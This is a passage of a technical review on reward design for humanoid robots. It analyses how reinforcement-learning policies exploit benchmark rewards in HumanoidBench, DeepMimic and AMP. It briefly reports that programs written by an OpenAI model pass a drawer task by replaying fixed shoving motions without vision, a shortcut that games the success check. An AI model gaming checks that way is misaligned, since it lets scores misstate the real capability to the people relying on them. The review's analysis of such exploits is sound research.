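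Tolerance functions have a similar weakness, because a quantity has no effect on the reward while it stays inside the acceptable range. On HumanoidBench's walk task, the robot can lean up to 26 degrees without losing reward, so how far it leans within that range can depend on side effects.

### The usual penalties

Engineers normally cover the remaining joints and movements with penalties. In the table, τ is a joint's torque, q its angle, q̇ its angular velocity and a_t the action for that joint at step t. Each formula is a sum over joints, which the engineer multiplies by a weight and subtracts from the reward.

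| Penalty | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| torque | Σ τ² | fast movements that need little force |
| power | Σ \|τ × q̇\| | an awkward position held still |
| action rate | Σ (a_t − a_{t−1})² | slow swaying, or a fixed odd posture |
| joint limit | Σ (distance past a soft limit) | anything within the soft limits |
| default posture | Σ (q − q₀)² | small, rapid shaking |

A soft limit is an angle slightly short of the joint's physical stop. The posture penalty resembles the standard-posture term that Meser and colleagues added for their planner.

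The action-rate penalty applies to shaking, which HumanoidBench's effort term does not measure. A steady input receives no penalty, while one that alternates between 5 and −5 changes by 10 at every step, so its penalty is 10², or 100, times the weight.

A stricter test for shaking uses the second difference, a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}, which measures how much the change in action differs from one step to the next. It is zero for an action that increases steadily from 0 to 1 to 2, and −20 for one that goes from −5 to 5 and back to −5. Penalising its square therefore discourages shaking but allows a large, steady movement.

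None of these penalties covers everything, so engineers combine several. They then have to choose the weights, and changing one weight can alter the effect of the others.

### Energy and familiar gaits

Penalising energy use is appealing because one physical quantity involves every motor. The best evidence that it produces natural movement comes from a four-legged robot. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the Unitree A1, which has 12 motors, with the reward

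r = −20|v_x − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 Σ(τ × q̇) + 20v*

where v_x is forward speed, v* the target speed, v_y sideways speed and ω the rate of turning. The last term is a bonus for staying up. The speed error enters as an absolute value, not a bell curve, so even a small error has a proportional cost.

Separate policies for three target speeds were trained with the same reward weights. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s, with diagonally opposite legs landing together, and bounded at 1.5 m/s, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. Nobody had programmed these gaits. Compared with a model-based controller that didn't minimise energy, the learned policies used 65% less energy per metre when walking and 47% less when trotting, but only 3% less when bounding.

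Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals by calculating the Froude number, v²/(g × h), where g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to change gait at similar Froude numbers. The robot's values were 0.059 for walking, 0.316 for trotting and 1.110 for bouncing, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep.

When the researchers removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, a movement that could burn out real motors. With the energy term, torque, foot slip, joint speed and changes in action all fell during training, although the reward didn't penalise any of them directly.

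But minimising energy wasn't sufficient. The successful policies had also trained on slightly uneven ground. When Fu and colleagues used the same energy term on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. The uneven ground made the robot lift its feet higher and recover from disturbances, neither of which the reward specified.

The results may not carry over to humanoids, since four legs are much easier to balance on than two. An energy term also does not penalise a joint for staying still. Mechanical power is torque times velocity, so a motionless waist uses none, even at 45 degrees, and minimising energy alone would not have straightened Bora's robot.

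### Penalties can make a robot timid

Under Fu and colleagues' formula, an energy penalty can also discourage a robot from moving. At a target speed of 0.375 m/s, a robot standing still loses 7.5 for the speed error, gains 7.5 for staying up and uses no mechanical power, for a total of zero. A robot walking exactly at the target speed earns 7.5 − 0.04P, where P is its mechanical power in watts, so walking scores higher than standing still if it takes less than about 188 watts. If the energy weight were ten times larger, the limit would be about 19 watts, and a robot that still walks clumsily might score higher by standing still. Even with the weight they used, the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to walk.

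Humanoid researchers have seen similar effects. When Seo and colleagues strengthened the penalties, the policy they trained with PPO walked too slowly. In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to get up from the floor. They warn that giving energy too much weight in the reward may prevent the robot from standing.

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback on an 80-kilogram humanoid made by XPENG, a Chinese carmaker. Their policy has to copy recorded human movements from a collection of more than 55,000 clips. They divide the usual penalties into two groups. One covers physical limits, such as joint range, maximum torque and foot slip. The other covers effort and smoothness, including torque, acceleration and action rate. They argue that the first group rules out what the robot can't or shouldn't do, while the second reflects a preference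 for cautious movement, which hinders the policy when a clip requires a jump or a sudden turn.

To test this, they removed the effort and smoothness penalties and kept the physical ones. They also tried encouraging smoothness outside the reward by adding a term to the training loss that acts directly on the neural network's output. One version penalised changes between successive outputs, and another penalised their second difference. The table gives the share of unseen clips that each policy copied within fixed error limits, along with its average action rate.

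| Where smoothness is encouraged | Ordinary clips | Harder clips | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 |
| In the loss, successive outputs | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 |
| In the loss, second difference | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 |

Without the penalties, the failure rate on the harder clips fell from 8.2% to 4.7%, but the action rate nearly tripled. Rapid shaking increased on 4,309 of 4,319 clips, and Jiang and colleagues consider this policy unsuitable for a real robot. With the second-difference loss, movement was nearly as smooth as with the original penalties, and the policy kept about half of the improvement in success.

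These results support the claim that the original penalties held the robot back. However, Jiang and colleagues compared only one set of penalty weights with none, so lighter penalties might have achieved a similar compromise. Their final policy, after further training stages, had an action rate of 1.03, almost twice the original. They haven't yet published systematic tests on a real robot.

Some clips still contained a slow sway after the second-difference loss was added. The sway changes so little from one step to the next that it adds almost nothing to the loss, and giving the loss more weight didn't remove it.

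The case for dropping penalties is also weaker when there are no recorded movements to copy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the recorded clip specifies where the whole body should be, so the limbs still have targets without the penalties. On HumanoidBench's walk task, the effort term is the only part of the reward that applies to the arms.

### Budgets instead of weights

A fixed weight on energy encourages the robot to save energy even when it's already using an acceptable amount. Constrained training replaces the weight with a budget. The engineer asks for the highest return R(π) among policies π whose energy use E(π) stays within a limit d. A common method combines the two in one formula:

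R(π) − λ × (E(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy with the weight λ fixed and updating λ. The second step raises λ if the robot exceeds its energy budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the robot stays within the budget.

*ECO* (2026) uses this method for humanoid walking, with one constraint on energy and another on how far the robot departs from a reference movement. These replace an earlier reward's penalties on torque and joint velocity and its bonus for matching reference joint positions. Unlike a weight of 0.04, an energy limit has a physical meaning, so an engineer can choose it from what the motors and battery allow.

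In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained several legged robots of different builds with both rewards and constraints, and needed to tune only one reward coefficient.

Constraints can also be too strict. *CaT* (2024) found that learning failed completely when the training method enforced constraints rigidly, because the robot could no longer explore. The robot learned to cross a parkour course with a gentler method, which ends episodes at random when the robot breaks a constraint. In one version, constraints defined the whole locomotion task.

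A budget still covers only the quantities that someone has listed. If Bora had thought to include the waist, a budget would have kept that joint away from its limit, but so would an ordinary penalty.

### One policy, several preferences

Multi-objective training keeps the weights but lets the user change them after training. Li and colleagues give their policy two weights as input, one for each of two conflicting goals. The weights add up to 1 and vary at random during training, so the policy learns to behave under each combination.

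When the G1 gets up from the floor, the goals are to save energy and withstand pushes. The researchers tested each setting in 1,000 parallel simulations and also tested an earlier method with fixed weights.

| Weight on energy | Weight on withstanding pushes | Energy used | Stayed up after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 J | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 J | 76% |
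| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 92% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 J | 97% |
| Earlier method | | 550 J | 69% |

Moving from equal weights to the next row raises energy use by 13% and prevents about two-thirds of the falls. The last step raises energy use by another 14% and adds only five percentage points. An engineer who trained with one fixed set of weights would see only one row. The earlier method is worse than the equal-weight setting on both measures, so no weighting of the two would justify choosing it.

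Walking involves a similar trade-off. As the preference shifted from stability to long strides, average stride length increased from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, but a push sent the robot 0.85 metres off course instead of 0.23.

The method handles only two goals at a time, and the other reward terms have fixed weights. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on a real G1 as in simulation. With all the weight on energy, the robot got up with little effort but soon lost its balance when someone pushed it.

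## Episode endings and partial credit

Penalty terms apply only to steps within an episode. If the episode ends as soon as a box reaches its target, the return is the same whether the robot is then standing or falling. Partial credit for finishing some of a task also shapes what the robot learns. Episode endings and partial credit matter most in manipulation, where a task usually has a finishing point and several stages before it.

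### Pushing a box and falling over

In HumanoidBench's push task, a box and its target start at random points on a table, and the robot has up to 500 steps to bring them together. Sferrazza and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = 1,000 × success − d_goal − 0.1 × d_hand

where d_goal is the distance in metres from the box to the target and d_hand is the distance from the box to the robot's left hand. Success is 1 when the box is within 5 cm of the target, and the episode ends at that moment. The formula has no posture term. The task also has no rule that ends the episode after a fall.

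If the box starts half a metre from both the target and the hand, each step subtracts 0.55 points, and a robot that does nothing finishes with −275. A robot that delivers the box in one second (50 steps) scores about 970, and one that takes the full ten seconds scores about 725. Both pass the threshold of 700, and neither would lose points for falling onto the table.

Discounting makes speed more valuable. With γ = 0.99, the 1,000 points are worth about 605 at the start of the episode if they arrive after 50 steps, but only 366 after 100. A lunge that saves one second therefore increases the discounted return substantially.

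The box only has to be inside the 10 cm target zone for one control step, so it doesn't have to stop there. A box sliding through the middle of the zone at 1 m/s stays inside for a tenth of a second, or five steps. Swiping the box through with a forearm therefore counts as much as placing it carefully.

The 2024 results on this task are hard to interpret. DreamerV3's maximum return was 1,000.0, which implies almost no distance penalties, so the box probably started next to its target in those episodes. Its average return was −1,252, a loss of 2.5 points per step. Unless the robot moved far away, the box must on average have been more than two metres from the target, presumably because the robot had knocked it off the table.

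### The planner's lunge

Meser and colleagues gave the push reward to their planner, which looked one second ahead on this task. The robot threw itself at the box and ended up in postures it could not recover from. When they used their own cost function instead, the robot kept its balance while pushing. They then made a new target appear whenever the box reached the current one, so the robot had to repeat the task.

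The planner's cost function combines the seven stability terms that steadied its walk with three distances, one from the box to its target and one from each hand to the box. These distances guide the planner towards the box while it is still far from completing the task.

Average squared joint velocity, their measure of shaking, was lower with their own cost on all three tasks.

| Task | HumanoidBench reward | Meser and colleagues' cost |
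|---|---|---|
| stand | 1.49 | 0.01 |
| walk | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| push | 1.66 | 1.60 |

Only the stand result shows a clear difference. On walk, the spread between runs under HumanoidBench's reward was 0.87, much larger than the gap. The push figures are almost the same, which the researchers attribute to the short episodes. This measure therefore can't distinguish the lunge from the balanced push.

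The evidence on push is a sequence of images, with no count of falls. The planner's cost function assumes a maximum reward of 1 per step, which suits stand and walk, but a successful push gives a reward of 1,000, and Meser and colleagues don't explain how they rescaled it. Still, one would expect the lunge from the formula.

A similar failure appears in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies to reach goals quickly. In the basic version, a simulated humanoid ran at its target at full speed and collapsed on arrival, and a robot arm hit a cube so hard that it slid past its target. A version that rewards time spent at the goal taught the humanoid to slow down and stay on its feet. A four-legged "ant" trained with the basic version overshot its target, but it could easily recover, so it turned round and still succeeded every time.

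### Two seconds or twenty

Meser and colleagues criticise HumanoidBench's episodes as too short. They say a walk or stand episode lasts two seconds, the point after which the planner's reward on walk collapsed. But Sferrazza and colleagues specify 1,000 steps at 50 actions per second, or 20 seconds.

The step counts in the two papers probably refer to different kinds of steps. HumanoidBench's simulator advances the physics by 0.002 seconds per step, so at 50 actions per second each action covers ten physics steps. This is called frame skip or action repeat, and *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that it has a significant effect on learning. A thousand physics steps last two seconds. The push task fits the same explanation, because 500 physics steps last one second, and Meser and colleagues report one-second push episodes. They may have kept the number of steps but lost the frame skip when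 they moved the tasks to their own software. This is an inference from the published numbers, since neither paper discusses the discrepancy.

If it is right, the criticism of short walk episodes doesn't apply to policies trained on the original benchmark. A robot that walks perfectly for two seconds and then collapses would earn about 100 points out of 1,000. The planner's fall on the walk task would then be due more to looking only 0.35 seconds ahead, a weakness that the extra stability terms compensated for. Comparing the planner's two-second scores with those of policies that had to last 20 seconds would also be unfair.

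The criticism of push still stands, because the episode ends when the box reaches its goal, however one counts the steps. Meser and colleagues recommend longer episodes and repeated tasks with changing goals. If the robot had to push five boxes in turn, one that fell after the first would earn about 1,000 points, while one that stayed up could earn nearly 5,000, so a robot would lose about 4,000 points by falling even if the reward had no posture term.

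Sferrazza and colleagues had also used repeated goals elsewhere in their work. They trained a policy to reach a point with the robot's left hand, and moved the point each time the hand got there. They also pushed the robot's body at random during training, which took 2 billion steps and 36 hours. They then froze this policy and trained a second one to set its targets. When they used DreamerV3 to train the second policy, the combination achieved very high success rates on the push task. It helped less on the package task, where the robot got closer to picking up the box but had never practised lifting. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeated goals, since the robot also had extra training and a simpler choice of actions.

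### When finishing early costs points

Package, in which the robot carries a box to a target, has the opposite problem to push. Its reward is

R = 1,000 × success + stable + height − 3 × d_goal − 0.1 × (d_left + d_right)

where stable is the posture and effort term from the walk task, height is the package's height in metres, capped at 1, and the last two distances run from the package to each hand. The episode ends when the package is within 10 cm of the target.

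Suppose the target is a metre above the floor. A robot that stands well and holds the package 11 cm away from it, with each hand 30 cm from the package's centre, earns

1 + 1 − 0.33 − 0.06 = 1.61

per step. Delivering the package would stop this income. The highest return therefore goes to a robot that waits beside the target and delivers on the last step.

Discounted training favours the sensible behaviour, which is to deliver the package. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth only 1.61/(1 − 0.99) = 161 points, against 1,000 for delivering now. The training objective and the benchmark score therefore rank the two policies differently. The success threshold of 1,500 makes this worse. Apart from the bonus, no step can give more than 2 points, so a robot that delivers the package in under five seconds can't pass.

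The basketball task has the same flaw. A basket adds 1,000 to the return and ends the episode, every other step adds at most 1, and the threshold is 1,200. A robot that scores within four seconds therefore fails the benchmark's test. The robot trained with FastDSAC let the ball bounce off its torso and had a return of about 1,030. Under the published formula, the return from a 500-step episode without a basket can't exceed 500, so that robot must have scored often despite falling below the threshold.

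The formula also helps explain the bounce. It switches from the catching stage to the throwing stage when the ball first hits anything, so contact with the torso counts as a catch.

### Reaching almost far enough

In the reach task, the robot must bring its left hand to a random point. At each step it receives up to 5 points for keeping its pelvis upright, 5 more if the hand is within a metre of the target and another 10 if it is within 5 cm. It also receives a tiny penalty for speed.

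A robot that stands upright with its hand within a metre of the target earns 10 points per step, or 10,000 over an episode. In 2024, DreamerV3 had the best maximum return, 9,832, and TD-MPC2 reached 9,728. Both returns are just short of 10,000, which suggests that the two learners found this position and seldom touched the target. The returns alone can't prove this, since a robot that stood badly but occasionally touched the target could earn the same.

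The success threshold here is 12,000, which a robot can't reach just by standing near the target. Even with full marks for posture and closeness, it must also keep its hand on the target for at least 200 steps, or four seconds. With a threshold of 9,000, standing nearby would have counted as success.

The bigger problem is the gap between the two bonuses, where moving the hand from 90 cm to 10 cm from the target doesn't change the reward. The 5 cm sphere around the target has 1/8,000 the volume of the 1 m sphere, so a hand moving at random inside the larger sphere would rarely enter the smaller one. A bonus that rose steadily as the hand approached the target would reward progress between the two.

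Steady credit creates resting places of its own, however. *SkillBlender* (2025) trains humanoids by combining basic skills, and one of its box rewards is

R = 5 × exp(−4 × d_box) + 5 × exp(−4 × d_wrist)

where d_box is the distance from the box to its target and d_wrist is the distance from the wrists to the box. If the box is half a metre from its target, a robot that puts its wrists on the box and stops there earns 5.7 out of 10. Another of the paper's box rewards gives the wrist term a weight of 1 instead of 5. The same behaviour then earns 1.7 out of 6, which leaves much more to gain by moving the box.

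Dropping partial credit doesn't work for every task. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) compared reward formulas for a simulated human arm that had to press buttons. Every model trained without a bonus for completion failed. But when the arm had to choose the right button, the reward also needed a term for distance. With some versions of that term, the arm stayed on the previous button instead of moving to the next.

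### Doors, hurdles and the high bar

The door task asks the robot to pull a door open and walk through it. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = 0.1 × stable + 0.45 × door + 0.05 × latch + 0.05 × hand + 0.35 × passage

The hand term rewards having a hand near the door, and the passage term rises over the last metre before a line beyond the doorway. A robot that stands at the closed door with the latch turned earns 0.2 per step, or 200 points over 1,000 steps, plus some of the passage credit if it stands close. The best maximum return in 2024 was 336, which fits Sferrazza and colleagues' observation that the robot turned the latch but struggled to pull the door.

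The door term makes this harder to learn. It equals the square of the opening angle in radians, up to a maximum of 1, so opening the door by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds only 0.0045 to the reward at each step. The robot gets almost no reward for the first few degrees of pulling, which it has to discover.

A more capable learner might find a loophole here. A robot that holds the door open but doesn't go through earns 0.65 per step, or 0.825 if it also stands where the passage term is half its maximum. It earns 0.375 in the same position before the door opens. A robot that stands there passes the threshold of 600 without ever walking through, as long as it opens the door within ten seconds.

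On the hurdle task, the reward falls to a tenth of its value while the robot touches a hurdle. The policies that braced for the collision received this reduced reward. Sferrazza and colleagues call jumping a hard exploration problem, and note that in earlier work a simpler two-dimensional walker learned to jump from a reward for moving forward. A robot's first attempt at a jump is likely to end in a fall, and it then loses the reward for running as well.

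The highbar reward multiplies terms for effort, body angle and foot height. The angle term is linear and equals zero when the robot hangs normally, and the foot-height term stays at zero until the feet rise above 2.8 metres. A robot that holds on without swinging therefore gets almost no reward.

| Task | Reported or likely behaviour | Would the intended behaviour earn clearly more? | Diagnosis |
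|---|---|---|---|
| push | lunges at the box and loses balance | no | exploitation |
| reach | stands with its hand near the target | yes, up to twice as much | failure to explore |
| hurdle | braces and runs into the hurdle | yes | failure to explore |
| highbar | holds on without swinging | yes | failure to explore |
| door | turns the latch but doesn't open the door | yes | failure to explore and coordinate |

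Only the push behaviour would persist with a perfect learner. On the other four tasks, the robot sticks with its current behaviour because it earns partial credit, or because risky attempts could lose that credit and so lower the expected return. A better learner could get past that behaviour.

### Ending the episode after a fall

Ending the episode after a fall works like a penalty equal to all the reward the robot could still have earned. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, notes that without this rule, early training data consists mostly of a character struggling on the ground, and much of the network's capacity is used on situations that don't matter.

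Hansen and colleagues' rule that only the feet may touch the floor didn't prevent the roll up the stairs, but it evidently prevented worse behavior. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* reports that without the rule, TD-MPC2 "degenerates to highly unrealistic behavior".

Strict rules also exclude useful movements. A humanoid that may touch the floor only with its feet can't crawl, kneel to lift a box or get up after a fall. HumanoidBench's crawl task therefore has no fall rule.

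The sign of the reward at each step determines whether ending an episode early lowers the robot's total reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes one in which an agent can keep moving between two states or enter a third that ends the episode. The agent should keep moving if every step gives a reward of +1 and end the episode at once if every step gives −1.

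The push task is in the second situation until the box reaches its target. If its designers ended the episode when the robot fell and changed nothing else, an unskilled robot would learn to fall. It would lose about 28 points by falling after one second, but 275 by standing at the table for ten seconds without moving the box.

Designers often discourage early endings with a survival reward, a constant amount for each step before the episode ends. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids from human motion, uses one for this purpose and to keep the total reward positive. The drawback is that a humanoid can also earn this reward by standing still.

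Suppose survival pays 5 points per step and walking adds 1. A robot that stands safely for 1,000 steps earns 5,000. If walking carries a 0.1% chance of a fall at each step, an episode lasts 632 steps on average, and walking earns about

6 × 632 ≈ 3,790.

The robot earns more by standing still. Walking earns more only when the robot falls in fewer than about a third of its episodes, and it can't get that good without practice. With no survival reward, walking would earn 632 and standing nothing.

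The Gym Humanoid has similar numbers, although the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling. People who automate reward design now plan for this problem. *ROOT* (2026) prompts a language model to propose rewards, with a warning that a surviving policy with low forward speed "is alive but not moving".

### Boxes, drawers and bottles

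There are few clear published cases of a humanoid kicking or knocking an object into place to collect a reward. The closest recent one is in *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), where a Unitree G1 moves a heavy box by tilting it and turning it from corner to corner. When the reward covered only transport, the robot dragged the box or pushed it unstably. The researchers added rewards for pivoting, along with a reference movement paced by the robot's progress. The real robot then moved the box forward by more than a metre in all five trials.

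Whether dragging was exploitation depends on the purpose. Dragging moved the box, which was all the reward measured, but the designers wanted a controlled gait. In other projects, pushing with the body is the task. In *Sumo* (2026), a simulated G1 pushed a 10 kg box with its arms and body and succeeded in nine of ten attempts. A pre-trained locomotion policy does the walking, so the pushing method doesn't have to discover how to balance. Similarly, the robot in *TWIST2* (2025) kicked a T-shaped box to its target in six of seven trials because its human demonstrations showed kicking. The demonstrations also included a forward step after each kick to keep the robot's balance, which the push reward leaves out.

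Designers who want the box carried can make later credit depend on earlier stages. In *FMP* (2026), the robot must raise the box by at least 40 cm before it can get credit for reaching the goal, so kicking the box along the floor doesn't advance the task. The box must then come to rest on the ground within half a metre of the goal. To help the robot find the later stages, 65% of training episodes start with the box partly lifted, on its way to the goal, or above the goal. The rest start with the box on the ground in front of the robot. The stage conditions still allow the robot to drop the box at the end.

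*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 household tasks for a simulated G1, makes several shortcuts harder. A success condition must hold for a full second, so a box that slid through its target would fail. In most tasks that involve moving an object, the robot must also let go of it. One task requires moving a sandwich with a spatula, and picking up the sandwich by hand counts as failure.

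The drawer-closing task remains easy to pass by force. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 96 to 100% of episodes by replaying a fixed sequence of joint movements that shoves the drawer shut, without using vision. One learning algorithm, DrQ-v2+, closed the drawer in 99% of episodes but scored zero on the other eight tasks in the main comparison. Shoving the drawer is a reasonable way to complete the task, but a high score isn't evidence that the robot can find a drawer by sight or control its force.

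A fall doesn't end a BiGym 2.0 episode, and success depends on the state of the objects rather than the robot's posture. Under the instructions for the coding agents, however, an episode with a fall counts as failed. A fixed controller handles balance throughout, which should also make lunging less likely than on HumanoidBench.

A robot can also knock an object over simply because it fails at the task. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid that learned from human data put away a shampoo bottle in two of five trials and knocked it over while reaching for it in the other three. It received no reward for knocking the bottle over. The same robot failed all five trials of a separate bottle-carrying task at different stages, so partial credit for a first grasp would have hidden how far it was from finishing.

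Strict rules against side effects can go wrong too. *CriticHack* (2026) studies rewards computed from images, which a robot could earn by moving an object its instructions didn't name. One simple remedy gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved. It failed on a drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers and lost their reward. A more selective correction, which reset the scene and rendered it again before scoring, worked better. On a stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated stacks of the wrong objects.

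The amount of partial credit can change which system looks best. *Workhorse* (2026) tested versions of a controller for 100 episodes each. The controller had to move three boxes within 120 seconds while the researchers pushed the simulated robot.

| Version | At least one box placed | All three placed, no fall | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86% | 64% | 15% |
| Without varied commands in training | 98% | 52% | 23% |

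The second version beats the full system if one box is enough, but loses if the robot has to finish the task and stay standing.

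## Human motion data as a constraint, and its own failures

Posture terms, fall rules and stage conditions all depend on someone foreseeing a particular failure. Rewarding a robot for resembling a recording of a person walking discourages many failures that nobody has listed, because it gives every joint a target, and people don't walk with their waist twisted 45 degrees or collapse when they arrive. But a learner can raise the measured resemblance without moving as the person did.

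### Tracking a recorded clip

*DeepMimic* uses a tracking reward, which pays a simulated character for matching one clip moment by moment.

1. Engineers fit the clip to the simulated body, which gives a target pose for every instant.
2. The policy's input includes a phase, a number that rises from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and so indicates which pose is due.
3. At every step, the simulator compares the body with the due pose and computes an imitation reward.
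4. PPO trains the policy on a weighted sum of the imitation reward and a task reward.

The imitation reward has four parts:

r_I = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each part equals exp(−k × E), where E is a sum of squared errors.

| Part | Errors that go into E | k |
|---|---|---|
| pose | joint angles, in radians | 2 |
| velocity | joint speeds, in radians per second | 0.1 |
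| hands and feet | distances from their target positions, in metres | 40 |
| centre of mass | distance from its target position, in metres | 10 |

Each part of the imitation reward equals 1 when the motion matches the recording perfectly. A waist 45 degrees (0.785 radians) from its recorded angle adds 0.617 to the pose error, which cuts the pose part to exp(−1.23) ≈ 0.29 and the imitation reward by about 0.46 per step. That loss is far larger than the small side benefits that can push an unrewarded joint to its limit.

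The full reward is 0.7 × r_I + 0.3 × r_G, where r_G is the task reward. To find out what each term contributes, the researchers also trained policies on one term alone. The table gives success rates over 100 trials on two tasks, kicking a target and throwing a ball at a target about three metres away.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| spin kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
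| baseball pitch | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation alone wasn't enough, since the recorded kick or pitch usually missed. With the task reward alone, the thrower ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward depends only on how close the ball gets to the target, so running there counted as a good solution, and this policy had the highest success rate of the three.

### Miming on the floor

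The tracking reward also has loopholes, and *DeepMimic* uses two training features to close them. One ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground, with no reward for the remaining time. The other starts each episode at a random point in the clip, so that the character experiences the middle of a backflip before it has learned to jump. *DeepMimic* tests the features by removing each in turn and measuring the return as a fraction of the maximum.

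| Skill | Both features | Fixed starting pose | No early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without the early ending, characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground. The reward formula helps explain why. It gives 75% of the weight to joint angles and speeds, many of which a body on its back can reproduce, and only 25% to the positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass. Miming still earned less than half as much as the real flip, so a better learner would have abandoned it. Training got stuck on a mediocre solution, as it did with bracing for the hurdles on HumanoidBench.

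The fixed starting pose led to a failure that is harder to spot. Instead of flipping, the character made a small backward hop and stayed upright, and its return was only 8% below that of the policy that did the backflip. A botched landing lowers the return by more than that, so a character that can't yet land the flip gets a higher return by hopping. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour in repeat runs.

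### A learned judge of style

Tracking ties the robot to a particular clip and its timing, which is awkward when the robot has to turn, speed up or wait. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021) instead rewards a general resemblance to a collection of clips.

1. The researchers gather clips without labelling them. The largest set has 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight people.
2. The policy controls the character, and the simulator records each pair of successive states, a thirtieth of a second apart.
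3. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the policy.
4. A formula converts the discriminator's output into a style reward.
5. The policy trains on style and task together, and the cycle repeats with its new movements.

Write D for the discriminator's output. Its training minimises

average of (D − 1)² over recorded pairs + average of (D + 1)² over generated pairs

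plus a penalty on steep changes in D around recorded movement, without which training was unstable. The style reward is

r_S = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²).

Suppose a movement has frequency p in the recordings and q in the policy's behaviour. The output that minimises p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)² is

D = (p − q)/(p + q).

With an ideal discriminator, a movement that never occurs in the recordings gets D = −1 and no style reward. A movement three times as common in the recordings as in the policy's motion gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.94. If the policy reproduces the recordings exactly, D is 0 everywhere and the style reward is 0.75. The reward is therefore highest for natural movements that the policy still makes too rarely.

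A discriminator trained alongside the policy can correct for exploits, which a fixed formula cannot do. If the policy finds an odd movement that the discriminator classifies as human, that movement soon enters the discriminator's training data as a generated example and loses its reward. HumanoidBench's walk formula is fixed, so it rewards a backwards hop indefinitely.

*AMP* gives the two rewards equal weight in all its task experiments:

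r = 0.5 × r_G + 0.5 × r_S

With a task reward between 0 and 1, a character that does the task fully and naturally earns 0.5 for the task and 0.375 for style, or 0.875 in total. One that does it by flailing earns only the 0.5. Flailing therefore no longer scores as well as a good gait, but because the two rewards are added, a policy can still raise its total by giving up 0.1 of style reward whenever that gains more than 0.1 of task reward.

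### How a style reward goes wrong

When *AMP* trained a character to imitate a front flip using only a style reward, the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Motion tracking can prevent this by ending the episode when the character's pose strays too far from the clip, but a style reward doesn't specify which pose the character should be in at each moment, so there is nothing to compare its pose with.

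The discriminator's inputs matter too. When it received joint positions but no velocities, a character that should have been rolling held one fixed pose on the ground. The discriminator could in principle have inferred speed from two successive poses, but for some movements that wasn't enough. Adding velocities fixed the problem. Someone therefore still has to choose what to measure, but now as inputs to the discriminator.

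The other known weakness is mode collapse, in which the policy copies a few of the recorded movements and ignores the rest, including some that would suit the task better. *T-GMP* (2026), which trains humanoids on varied terrain, warns that distinct styles can merge into one, so it gives the discriminator the terrain as an extra input. *SkillX* (2026), on humanoid football, uses a separate discriminator for each skill because a shared one gave ambiguous guidance.

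A natural movement can also come at the wrong time. *FMP* gives the example of a well-formed tennis swing that misses the ball. To address this, it uses a generative model of human movement as a prior that takes the situation into account, including the time until the ball arrives. During training, the system blends the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with random noise, and the model restores it to something a person might do in that situation. The robot earns reward when its actual movement is close to the restored version. With this prior, one policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes. Policies trained with a prior that ignored the situation, or with the task reward alone, did not learn both.

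### More return, less human

The largest comparison between reward-trained and data-constrained movement is in Meta's *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025). The method, FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization), trains a single policy to perform many tasks without retraining. The simulated body has 23 driven joints, each turning about three axes, and the training recordings total 8,902 clips, or about 29 hours.

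The policy takes an extra input z, a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. Two networks, F and B, learn to predict which states each behaviour will visit. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how often the robot will later be in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows behaviour z. Return is reward added up over visited states, so these predictions are enough to estimate the return of any behaviour under any reward. To handle a new reward r, the system samples states, computes

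z = average of r(s) × B(s)

and runs the policy with that z. The whole process, including the run, takes about 12 seconds.

During training, a discriminator compares the states that each behaviour visits with those in the recordings. Its score is part of the training objective, so every behaviour the policy can select has been trained partly to resemble human movement.

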